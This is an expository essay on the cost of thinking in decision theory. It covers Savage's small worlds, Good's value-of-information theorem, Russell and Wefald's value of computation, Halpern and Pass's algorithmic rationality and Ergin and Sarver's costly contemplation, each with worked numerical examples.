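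The reply about the ideal agent does not help anyone who lacks her abilities. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. By the standard, which requires logical omniscience, you should say "181 and 457". Hardly anyone could do that in time, and it would be odd to call everyone else irrational.

The reply about habits is more useful because it explains how someone can choose well with little thought. However, a habit maximises expected utility only in some circumstances, and someone has to find out which, by analysis or by trial and error.

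So if expected utility is a standard, we cannot object that it requires endless calculation, though we can still object that it is too coarse. Suppose two people miss the best act, one through carelessness and the other because finding it would have taken more effort than it was worth. Their choices fall short of the standard by the same amount, although only the careless person seems to have done anything wrong.

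### Small worlds inside a grand world

Savage returns to small worlds later in his book to ask when a simplified problem can stand in for the full one, which he calls the grand world. He illustrates the difference with Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money.

On the simplest analysis, Jones compares three sure outcomes. But a convertible is relatively fragile, and it is worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm, scenic place. He would regret buying any car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money, but he would be glad to have bought one if prices rose sharply. Owning the convertible is therefore a consequence in the small world but an act in the grand world, where its result depends on the holiday, his family's health and inflation. Savage thinks the same is true of the consequences in typical isolated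 decisions.

Now suppose Jones chooses among lottery tickets whose possible prizes are the two cars, a thousand dollars and nothing. A state of his small world specifies which prize each ticket wins. Each such state is an event in the grand world, since it leaves open everything else about his life. His preferences among tickets are his preferences among the corresponding grand-world acts. Savage shows that these preferences automatically satisfy P1 and P2, and also P7 if there are finitely many prizes. Whether they satisfy P3 to P6 depends on how one defines the small world.

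Even if they satisfy all seven, the probabilities may be wrong. Savage derives the small-world probability Q of an event B from the grand-world probability P. Let h be a better prize, g a worse one, and E the expected value in the grand world. Then

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g given B) / E(h − g).

Q therefore equals P only if the better prize's average advantage is the same given B as overall. If that advantage is larger given B, Jones is keener to bet on B, so Q, which is inferred from his bets, overstates how probable he finds B.

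Savage's example uses a unit square. The states of the grand world are the points (x, y) in the square, and the probability of any region is its area. The states of the small world are the square's vertical lines, so they specify x but not y. Each prize is either nothing or some multiple of a single prize h, whose value may differ from point to point.

Savage leaves h general. To connect the example with Jones, let x be how warm the summer will be, let y be how long his holiday will be, and let the convertible be worth 4xy to him. It is then worth 1 on average across the whole square, 1/2 across the cooler half and 3/2 across the warmer half.

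| Event | Probability in the grand world | Value of winning the convertible if the event holds | Probability in the small world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool summer (x ≤ 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Warm summer (x > 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Jones considers the two kinds of summer equally probable. But he would much rather win a convertible in a warm summer, so the small world assigns a warm summer a probability of 3/4. All the prizes are multiples of the same thing (a half share in the car, for example, is worth 2xy), so his bets satisfy every postulate, and no consistency check within the small world would reveal the error.

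The expected-utility formula still ranks Jones's tickets correctly if he uses the small-world probabilities throughout. But he can misvalue the tickets if he builds the table from separate judgements. If he combines his real probability of 1/2 with the car's average worth of 1, he values each ticket at 1/2, and might give up 0.4 in utility for the cool-summer ticket, which is worth only 0.25 to him.

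Jones can detect the mistake by considering a different kind of prize. If money is worth the same to him in every state, he will be indifferent between betting on a cool summer and betting on a warm one when the prize is money, but not when it is the convertible. This violates P4, under which the prize should not affect which event he would rather bet on. But to know that money is worth the same in every state, he has to think about inflation, illness and the other things he was supposed to be able to leave out of the small world.

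Savage saw this difficulty but found no way to check the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought there was little danger of being misled in practice. His strongest example was a lottery with numbers drawn from a drum, because the numbers affect a person's life only through the prizes. He still regarded the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution.

Binmore's comparison with geometry is too favourable to small worlds here. Euclid's geometry becomes more accurate for a triangle on the earth's surface as the triangle shrinks. Making a small world smaller does not necessarily make it more accurate, because Jones's error comes from what he left out.

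### Choosing the small world

The man in the kitchen must decide what to include before he can fill in his table. Savage said that he could not formulate criteria for this choice and doubted that anyone could state complete and precise ones. He thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. He reassured readers mainly by saying that everyone has a lot of practice making such choices and that people largely agree about them.

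The choice of small world can change the decision, however. With the utilities used earlier and a probability of 0.8 that the sixth egg is good, breaking it into the saucer was worth 8.6 and breaking it into the bowl 8.0. Those values came from a table in which a rotten egg always ruins the omelet. Suppose the man adds columns for the possibility that it does not, gives this possibility a probability of 1/2, and assigns the resulting omelet a utility of 9. The bowl is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 9) = 8.9, more than the saucer's 8.6. The extra columns would not have changed the decision if he had thought it very likely that one rotten egg ruins an omelet, so he may not know whether they are worth adding until he has added them.

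One can reply that every method of reasoning leaves such choices open. Logic, for instance, does not determine which of our beliefs we should check for contradictions. This is a fair defence of the postulates as a check on consistency. But a rule that we should apply the theory only to small problems is supposed to keep our thinking manageable, and to follow it we need to know when a problem is small enough. In familiar problems, like the omelet, we can tell from habit with almost no effort. In unfamiliar ones, the hardest thinking may come before there is a table to fill in, and the theory does not account for that thinking either.

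### Whether there are preferences to find

The small-problems view also assumes that, once the table is small, the agent has preferences that can be checked against the postulates. The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) questions this in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that people construct their probabilities and preferences, as well as the small worlds in which they make these judgements. He says that Savage's argument relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so its defenders cannot dismiss evidence about how people choose by saying that the theory concerns only how they should choose.

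Shafer sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares the agent's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. He thinks the comparison is sometimes convincing, but that another kind of argument can be better. If he is right, case analysis helps to create the ranking from which the theory starts, and does not just reveal one that the agent already had.

Part of Savage's position survives this objection, because a rule of consistency can apply to preferences whether people discover or construct them, just as a rule against contradiction applies to both new and old beliefs. Savage also describes something like construction. When he examines three preferences that form a cycle, he finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference.

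Shafer's objection is more serious for someone who is still thinking and has no definite preference. Savage values consistency because he feels uncomfortable without it. He admits that he could not really refute someone who felt no such discomfort and preferred to follow their own taste. It is even harder to see why someone should construct a complete ranking when a simpler argument would settle the one choice she faces.

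### State spaces that the agent has to construct

Even a problem with very few options may need an artificial set of states. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, find the postulates more compelling when the states come naturally with the problem than when someone has to construct them. They illustrate this with one of Daniel Ellsberg's experiments. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. A second contains 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour.

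Many people would rather make either bet on the known urn than either bet on the unknown one. To test such preferences against P2, we need states that specify the colour drawn from each urn. The column headings below list the colour from the known urn first.

| Bet | Black, black | Black, red | Red, black | Red, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black from the known urn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red from the known urn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
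| Black from the unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red from the unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone prefers black from the known urn to red from the unknown urn. These bets pay the same in the two middle columns, where the balls have different colours. If we change the shared entries in those columns from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, the bets become black from the unknown urn and red from the known urn. P2 therefore requires her to prefer black from the unknown urn to red from the known urn, but she does not, so she violates P2.

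Gilboa and colleagues object that the event "the balls have different colours" is contrived, because she will draw from only one urn and so will never find out whether it holds. The table also defines 2⁴ = 16 acts, of which only four are available. With five urns there would be ten available bets and more than four billion acts. They argue that violating P2 may sometimes be less irrational than inventing a precise probability to satisfy it. Someone choosing which of two industries to start a business in faces the same difficulty. A state has to specify how she would do in each, but she will learn the answer for only one.

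However, the problem cannot be only that she will never learn the true state. In Savage's omelet example, the man who throws away the sixth egg never learns whether it was good, yet the two states in his table are natural. The difference may be that he could have checked the egg, whereas nobody can observe how the business she did not start would have turned out. If so, many important decisions lack a natural set of states, even when there are only two options.

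Building such a table and ranking the extra acts takes effort, but Gilboa and colleagues' main objection is that people can lack information that thinking cannot supply. Even with unlimited, effortless thought, the person in Ellsberg's experiment could not work out how many balls in the second urn are black without looking inside.

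## The view that thinking is an act with a price

If calculation is an act that a person must decide on, as Savage suggested, the expected-utility formula stays the same but applies to more options. The man in the kitchen chooses among the bowl, the saucer and throwing the egg away, and he also chooses whether to compare them carefully, compare them roughly or act on his first idea. If he ranks these ways of thinking along with the acts, the effort of going through cases counts against an option, just as having to wash the saucer does. The regress that Savage suspected arises because deciding how much to think also takes thought.

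In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) gives a philosophical reason for this view. Countless conclusions follow from what a person knows, so the rules of logic cannot explain why she draws one rather than another. Icard proposes to judge an inference as we judge an action, by how well it serves the person's goals. For example, a waiter brings three dishes to a table, learns who ordered the first two, and infers who ordered the third. He could have inferred many other things, but this conclusion lets him serve the last dish.

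### Good's theorem on free information

The British statistician I. J. Good studied both free information and the cost of thinking. In 1967 he proved that an agent who follows Savage's theory never lowers her expected utility by taking in free information before she chooses. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) also credits Savage with a proof. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) identifies as forerunners an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

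The proof is short. Suppose the agent can find out which event of a partition p₁, …, pₘ is true, and write U(a given pᵢ) for the expected utility of act a if pᵢ holds. If she chooses now, she must use the same act in every case, and the most she can expect is

max over a of Σ P(pᵢ) U(a given pᵢ).

If she looks first, she can choose a different act for each result, and she expects

Σ P(pᵢ) × [max over a of U(a given pᵢ)].

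Let a* be the act she would choose now. Given each pᵢ, the best act is at least as good as a*. So when we sum over the partition, the second quantity is at least as large as the first.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet at even odds on a horse called Red Rum and a tipster who offers a free forecast. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse's chance of winning is 0.7 if he forecasts a win and 0.3 if he forecasts a loss. Without the tip, the bet is worth nothing on average. With it, the agent bets only when he forecasts a win, and the bet is then worth $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 on average. He forecasts a win half the time, so her expected gain before hearing him is $0.20, compared with zero if the tip were uninformative.

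Good's proof requires that making the observation take no money or time, forgo no opportunities, and not change any event on which the success of the acts depends. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalising, so that after learning p her probability for any event h becomes P(h and p)/P(p). The propositions she might learn must also form a partition.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which they think the last condition fails. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, which we can number from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two tickets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, so she should buy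 neither ticket. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, buys that ticket and loses. Looking is free, but it leads her to lose 60 cents in this way wherever the hand is.

The possible reports overlap, so what she might learn does not form a partition. Position 52 is compatible with both "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54". One could object that she would know which report she had received, and could then work out the exact position. Ahmed and Salow reply that people cannot always tell what their evidence is, though they accept that this is far from obvious. Their example may be relevant to case analysis, since a rough calculation also gives an answer only to within some margin.

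The usual explanation for other apparent exceptions, according to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that learning had a hidden cost, which the agent should weigh against the improvement in her choice. Good applied this reasoning to thought. As early as 1952, he wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" because of the cost of carrying out better ones (quoted in Halpern and Pass, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, 2011). In 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), he proposed controlling the search for chess moves in this way. He later introduced the term "type II rationality" for agents who deliberate the optimal amount before they act. By this standard, an agent who misses the best act is at fault if she was careless, but not if finding it wasn't worth the effort.

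### The value of a computation

Savage's formula for observations does not assign a value to a calculation. We can assign one only if we let the agent be uncertain about the result of her own thinking. She then gives one probability to the analysis coming out at 80 and another to it coming out at 0, even though an ideal reasoner would already know which is true.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory on this idea between 1988 and 1991. Let α be the act that looks best at the moment and S a computation the agent could perform. Let U([S]) be her expected utility if she performs S and then acts on what she finds. Yaxin Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, gives the value of S as

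V(S) = U([S]) − U(α).

U([S]) already includes the cost of the time that S takes. It is often clearer to write the net value, V(S), as benefit minus cost. Here "value of computation" means the benefit alone. *Reflection and Action under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman 1989) defines the expected value of computation as a net gain of this kind, and subtracts the cost when benefit and cost are additive. They may not be additive. For example, if a patient gets worse while the doctor thinks, the delay changes what each treatment is worth.

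Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives a formula for the benefit when the computation concerns an act that does not currently look best. Let m be the estimated worth of the current favourite, and p(x) the probability density for the new estimate x of its rival. The expected benefit is

∫ₘ^∞ p(x)(x − m) dx.

The integral starts at m because a new estimate below m would not change the agent's choice. So thinking about an act is useful only if it might change her choice, however much she would learn about the act.

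The agent therefore keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value. Then she takes the act that looks best.

### An example with two cases

Suppose the businessman in Savage's election example can keep his money, which is worth 50 to him whoever wins, or buy the property. He thinks the Republican and the Democrat are equally likely to win, but he has not worked out what the property would be worth under either. In each case it will turn out to be worth 0 or 80, which he considers equally likely, and learning its value in one case would not help him estimate its value in the other. Without analysis, he estimates the property at 40 in each case and therefore at 40 overall, so he would keep his money.

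If he analyses only the Republican case, the result is 80 half the time. His estimate for the property then becomes ½ × 80 + ½ × 40 = 60, and he buys. Otherwise his estimate becomes 20, and he keeps the 50. Before he starts, he can therefore expect ½ × 60 + ½ × 50 = 55, so the value of this computation is 5. Russell's formula gives the same answer, since half the time the new estimate exceeds 50 by 10.

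If he analyses both cases, there are four equally likely outcomes.

| Worth under the Republican | Worth under the Democrat | Expected worth of buying | Best act | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | buy | 80 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | keep the money | 50 |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | keep the money | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | keep the money | 50 |

The average result is 57.5. But he does not always need both analyses. If the first comes out at 0, the property can be worth at most 40, so he should keep his money without analysing the second case. If the first comes out at 80, his expected result from buying is 60. Analysing the second case before deciding would raise his expected result to ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65.

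Suppose each analysis costs c. The next table compares his possible policies, with c = 2 as an illustration.

| Policy | Expected result before costs | Average number of analyses | Net gain over 50 | Net gain if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse neither case | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyse only the first | 55 | 1 | 5 − c | 3 |
| Always analyse both | 57.5 | 2 | 7.5 − 2c | 3.5 |
| Analyse the first, and the second only if the first is 80 | 57.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 − 1.5c | 4.5 |

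The last policy is best whenever c is below 5. Half the time he rightly never considers the second case, because no answer could change what he does. If c is above 5, he should keep his money without analysing anything.

Learning who will win would be worth nothing to him by itself, since he estimates the property at 40 under either winner and would keep his money. But once he knew the winner, he would need to analyse only one case. He would buy if he found the property was worth 80 and otherwise keep his money, so he could expect ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65, less c.

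The price of thinking also explains Savage's observation that someone might name a different egg for a penny than for a dollar. If we divide all the businessman's payoffs by ten but keep c = 2, the first analysis is worth 0.5 instead of 5, so he should act without thinking. With the original payoffs, he should analyse at least one case.

### Thinking more than one step ahead

An agent who follows the stopping rule can stop deliberating too soon if he values each computation as though it were the last. Suppose the businessman's money is worth 65 to him instead of 50. One favourable analysis raises his estimate for the property only to 60, so neither analysis has any value by itself, and he stops under the rule. But there is a 1 in 4 chance that both cases come out at 80, which would make buying better by 15. If he ignores the one-step rule, analyses the first case, and goes on to the second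 only if the first is favourable, his expected gain is 3.75 − 1.5c, or 2.25 when c = 1.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best policy would stop. But the rule often stops too early, because changing one's mind may take several computations. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the one-step assumption "untenable in general".

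It can still work well in practice. Russell tested a refined version of their program at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. When the opponent looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games and lost two. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but Russell's examined about a sixtieth as many positions (about 76,000, against 4.6 million). These counts leave out the effort of choosing which position to examine next, which took formulas that Russell found hard to evaluate during play.

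The full problem, without the one-step assumption, is to find a policy that maximises

E[worth of the act finally chosen − cN],

where N is the number of computations performed. Hay and colleagues show that under the best policy the average N is at most 1/c times the value of knowing what each act is worth. In the businessman's original problem, a complete analysis is worth 7.5, so he should perform at most 7.5/c analyses on average.

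On average, an agent should not spend more on a decision than it is worth, but in some instances she should, as Hay and colleagues show with an example. She must choose between two acts. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and she considers these equally likely. She can run simulations of the second act, each of which succeeds or fails at the act's true rate. If success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. There is no limit on how many simulations that can take, so their total cost can exceed what the decision is worth.

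If she has seen equally many of each, she is as uncertain as when she began and can't recover what she has spent, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. Each time she is level, the probability that she will be level again after two more simulations is 4/9. About once in 1,500 times, she is level after every pair through eighteen simulations. By then she has spent 0.09, more than the 1/12 (about 0.083) that knowing the true rate would have been worth, even though she has made no mistake.

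### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe that no agent in a non-trivial environment can maximise expected utility at every instant, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Some procedures for choosing are still better than others. In Halpern and Pass's decision theory, the agent chooses a procedure, which is a program that takes in the agent's information and produces an act. They represent the program as a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer running one program).

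| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | the state |
| t | the program's input, that is, the information the agent starts with |
| M | the program |
| O(M, s, t) | the act that M produces on input t in state s |
| C(M, s, t) | the complexity of M on input t in state s |

Complexity may stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. Utility depends on the state, the input, the act and the complexity, and the expected utility of a program is

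U(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all combinations of state and input. This is Savage's formula with programs in place of acts and with one more argument in the utility function. Nothing requires the cost to be a simple subtraction.

A program's output and complexity depend on the state so that the agent can be unsure how long the program will run or what it will produce. Both are mathematical facts, so some of the states must be logically impossible, as are nine of the ten states for an unknown digit of π. For example, a composite number might be prime in one of the states. Halpern and Pass accept impossible states as the way to describe an agent who is not logically omniscient.

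In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent must say whether a whole number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. If the agent's program takes more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, the agent loses 10. Halpern and Pass do not give the payoff for a wrong answer here, but we assume −10 because in an earlier version with money, a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one wins.

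Suppose a program always gives the right answer but has only a 1 in 20 chance of meeting the deadline. A late answer is worth 0, because the loss of 10 for lateness cancels the 10 for being right. Running the program to the end therefore has an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 for passing at once. Running it until just before the deadline and passing if it has not finished is better than either, with an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. The agent could not express this plan if she had to choose among the three answers.

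For any particular number, one of two trivial programs, "say prime" and "say not prime", is both instant and correct. The problem therefore arises only if she chooses a program before she sees the number or is uncertain which program is correct.

### What it is worth to be told how to compute

Halpern and Pass use this framework to value information that makes a problem easier to solve. Suppose a safe contains a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the first 20. Knowing them reduces the combinations to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million. If the agent has time for 2²⁰ attempts, this raises the expected value of her search from about 95 cents to $1,000,000. The usual calculation gives the digits no value, because they leave the probability of each secret number at 1 in 1,000.

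They define the value of computational information as

E[sup over M of U(M given q)] − sup over M of U(M),

where q is the event that the agent will learn to be true from some partition, and E averages over the events she might learn. The formula has the same form as the value of an observation. It compares the best program she could choose after learning q with the best she could choose now. "Sup" replaces "max" because with infinitely many programs there may be no best one, only better and better ones.

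In the primality example, suppose the agent is certain that some program always answers correctly within the deadline, but does not know which. If she considers primes and composites equally likely and has no good test, she can expect little more than the 1 she gets for passing. Learning which program it is would raise this to 10, so the information is worth close to 9. But if the number is drawn at random from those below 2⁴⁰, only about one in 27 is prime. She can then say "not prime" every time and expect about 9.25, so the same information is worth only about 0.75.

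The same framework explains why people tend to give more weight to early evidence. Halpern and Pass imagine an agent who uses a series of signals to guess which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, and who loses a little utility for each signal she reads. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.7, a correct guess is worth 1, reading a signal subtracts 0.02, and she decides beforehand how many to read.

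| Signals read | Chance that the majority is right | Net expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

She should stop reading after five signals. She will then miss the next twenty even if they all point the other way, so her guess depends on the order in which the signals arrive. An observer who overlooked the effort of reading would think she was biased.

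### A limit instead of a price

A model can also represent the difficulty of thinking by limiting how much the agent can do, without charging for any of it. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) trace the charging approach to Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 work and the limiting approach to Abraham Neyman's 1985 work, both in game theory. The usual limit makes the agent a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and moves among them as signals arrive. It remembers only its current state.

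In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) review both methods and report that the economist Andrea Wilson was perhaps the first to apply the limit to a single agent's decision. Her agent resembles a juror who receives signals about guilt or innocence and must decide at some unknown time. A juror with unlimited memory would count every signal of each kind. Wilson proved that when the evidence is likely to continue for a long time, the best automaton ignores all but two kinds of signal, the strongest for each side. Its states form a line from "convinced of one answer" to "convinced of the other". At either end, it very rarely moves back, even after strong contrary evidence. Two such automata that start one step apart can therefore receive the same signals and finish at opposite ends.

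Halpern and colleagues extended this to a world that changes. In each round the agent can play safe for 0 or take a risk that yields 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each round there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that times switch from good to bad or back. The agent never sees her payoffs, and she gets a signal about the times only when she takes the risk. An agent who always knew the truth would average 0.5 per round, and one who chose at random would average 0. The automaton moves up on the most favourable of four signals, moves down on the least favourable and ignores the other two. At the bottom it plays safe and occasionally tries the risk again. This very crude procedure averaged more than 0.4 with five internal states, which is most of what perfect knowledge would provide. With only two states it averaged more than 0.15.

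A price can have the same effect as a fixed limit. Halpern and colleagues note that a suitable price for each internal condition will lead an agent to choose an automaton of any given size. But if the businessman could analyse only one case, he would analyse one whether the property was worth eighty dollars or eighty million, whereas with a price he would analyse more when more depended on it. A limit seems to describe memory better, because nobody can enlarge memory on demand, and a price seems to describe time better, because the agent could use the time for something else.

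### What these models still leave free

The businessman knew a great deal before he began. He knew that each analysis would come out at 0 or 80, how probable each result was, that the two were independent and what an analysis would cost. If he believes that c is 2 when it is really 8, he will follow the policy that seems to gain 4.5 and will lose 4.5 on average. Halpern and Pass concede that calculating such probabilities, and often the utilities too, takes computation of its own. Their agent may be uncertain how long a program will run, but she has a probability for every running time and pays nothing for it. (Some economists try to infer the cost from a person's choices among menus, but this tells an observer what thinking costs her and does not reduce the cost.)

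The computation needed to find the best policy is also left out. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass say explicitly that they do not charge players for computing which program is best. They consider this appropriate when players have learned, from trial or theory, how the programs behave. In unfamiliar problems, the omitted computation can be large. If each case can come out in two ways, two cases allow nine policies for choosing what to analyse next and when to stop. Three cases allow 244, four allow 238,145, and five allow more than 280 billion.

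An agent who works backwards from the last possible analysis does not have to compare them one by one. She needs to consider only what she might know at each stage. But each case may be unanalysed or have a result of 0 or 80, so twenty cases still give about 3.5 billion situations, as many as Alice's twenty pieces of news. If all the cases are alike, only the number of results of each kind matters, which leaves 231 situations. So deciding how much to think may take little computation when the problem is well organised, and a great deal when each case needs separate treatment.

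The formula also takes the agent's list of options as given, without counting the effort of compiling it. It ranks the programs on that list and leaves out any she has not thought of. In the primality example, being told the right program was worth nearly 9, which shows how much she can lose by having an incomplete list. But she could calculate that figure only because she already knew that such a program existed and what it would do for her. Halpern and Pass suggest that the set of programs could grow as she searches for new ones, with the effort of searching counted against her utility.

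## Models that infer the cost of thinking from choices

Halpern and Pass charge an agent for running a program, so they have to specify how large the charge is. Savage faced a similar problem with probability and solved it by inferring a person's probabilities from her bets. Some economists similarly infer the cost of thinking from a person's choices. If someone turns down a set of good options for a single decent one, she may be revealing how much effort it would take her to choose from the set.

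### Ergin's model of contemplation

These models concern preferences between menus, where a menu is a set of options from which the agent will choose later. The economist Haluk Ergin proposed one in *Costly Contemplation* (2003), and Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, extended it. Ergin's agent is unsure of her own tastes. If she has to choose between tuna and salmon, for example, the states are the moods she might turn out to be in. Before choosing, she can contemplate. She picks a partition π of the states, pays a cost c(π), and finds out which event of the partition holds. A menu A is then worth

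V(A) = max over π of { Σ over E in π of [ max over z in A of Σ over ω in E of P(ω)U(z, ω) ] − c(π) }.

The expression in square brackets is what event E contributes to her expected utility if she takes the best option for that event. Adding up the events and subtracting c(π) gives the net value of contemplating to that degree, and the outer maximum means that she contemplates as much as is worthwhile. (Ergin assumes that all states are equally probable, so he leaves out P(ω).)

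Ergin proved that, with finitely many options, preferences fit this formula exactly when adding options to a menu never makes it worse. Someone with no cost of thinking also satisfies this condition, so satisfying it is no evidence that thinking is costly.

The preferences do not determine the costs either. In the 2005 draft of their paper, Ergin and Sarver give an example with three options, which we can treat as dishes, and three equally probable states, which we can treat as moods. The table shows how much each dish contributes to expected utility in each mood.

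| Dish | First mood | Second mood | Third mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose it costs 3 to tell one mood from the other two, and 4 to tell all three apart. The full menu is then worth 12 − 4 = 8, and the menu of tuna and salmon is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The menu of tuna and soup is worth 5, the same as tuna alone, because contemplating would gain 2 and cost 3. If the costs were 4 and 5 instead, the three menus would be worth 7, 6 and 5. The order of all the menus would not change, so an observer who knows only that order cannot tell which costs are real.

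Lotteries can reveal whether the agent has the lower or the higher costs. Suppose a menu offers tuna or a fair lottery between salmon and soup. At the lower costs the menu is worth 5.5, so she prefers it to tuna alone. At the higher costs the menu is worth 5, the same as tuna alone, so she is indifferent.

### Planning before and after a coin toss

Ergin and Sarver therefore use menus of lotteries. They illustrate their main axiom with a coin toss that determines whether a diner goes to a seafood or a steak restaurant. She can either say beforehand what she would order at each, or order after the toss. In Savage's theory the timing makes no difference, because choosing after the toss amounts to choosing a plan before it. But if it takes effort to work out what she wants, she may prefer to wait.

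Suppose that at each restaurant an unplanned choice is worth 6 and a planned one 10, and that planning for one restaurant costs 3. If she knows where she is going, she plans and nets 7. If she has to do any planning before the toss, she has four options:

| Planning before the toss | Result at the seafood restaurant | Result at the steak restaurant | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither menu | 6 | 6 | 6 |
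| Seafood only | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Steak only | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Both menus | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She does best to plan neither. If she can wait for the toss before planning, she gets 7 again, so waiting is worth 1 to her.

She would plan if she knew the coin would land heads, and she would plan if she knew it would land tails, yet she does not plan when she doesn't know. This doesn't violate the businessman's principle, though it appears to, because "planning" means planning a different menu in each case. Before the toss, she cannot choose to plan only the menu that will come up, so no row of the table has a 7 in both columns. Planning neither menu is like breaking the egg into the saucer, which was the best act overall but not the best in either case. Her ranking of the four rows follows ordinary expected utility and violates none of Savage's postulates.

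The more likely a case is, the more reason she has to plan for it. Planning for a restaurant gains her 4 if she goes there and costs her 3 either way, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of going there is above 3/4. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, she would plan the seafood menu and expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 3 = 6.6.

### Aversion to contingent planning

The menu αA + (1 − α)B consists of contingent plans. Each plan names an option from A, which the decision maker receives with probability α, and an option from B, which she receives otherwise. Under Ergin and Sarver's axiom of aversion to contingent planning, if A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as αA + (1 − α)B. The diner's preferences satisfy the axiom, since each restaurant's menu is worth 7 to her when she knows where she is going, and the menu of plans is worth 6.

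The diner does violate independence, a standard axiom which says that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers αA + (1 − α)C to αB + (1 − α)C for any third menu C. Under this axiom, as under P2, what two options have in common doesn't affect which one she prefers. Together with the usual assumptions of ordering and continuity, independence implies that if A and B are equally good, a menu of plans for both is just as good. For the diner, that menu is worse by 1. So although her ranking of the four ways of planning fits Savage's theory, her ranking of menus violates a condition much like P2. An observer who sees only how she ranks menus can detect the violation but can't see the planning that explains it.

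Ergin and Sarver replace independence with a weaker condition. Suppose the diner's choice from a menu counts with probability α, and otherwise she receives a fixed dish. When she compares two menus offered on the same terms, her preference must not depend on which dish is fixed. The fixed dish requires no thought, so changing it does not affect how much thinking is worthwhile. Lowering α makes thinking less worthwhile, because her choice is less likely to count.

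They prove that preferences have a costly-contemplation representation exactly when they satisfy these two conditions as well as a strong form of continuity, the usual ordering, and Ergin's requirement that a menu be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.

### Reading off the cost

The example of the diner shows how an observer could use α to measure the cost of thinking. Suppose she gets what she chooses at the seafood restaurant with probability α, and otherwise gets a dish worth 0.

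| Probability that her choice counts | Value without planning | Value with planning | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The observer can measure the last column by finding a single dish, or a lottery between single dishes, that she likes as much as the menu. For every 0.1 drop in probability, the menu's value falls by 1 between 1 and 0.75, and by 0.6 below 0.75. The observer can conclude that a planned choice is worth 10 and an unplanned one 6. The steeper line would reach −3 at a probability of 0, so the cost of planning is 3.

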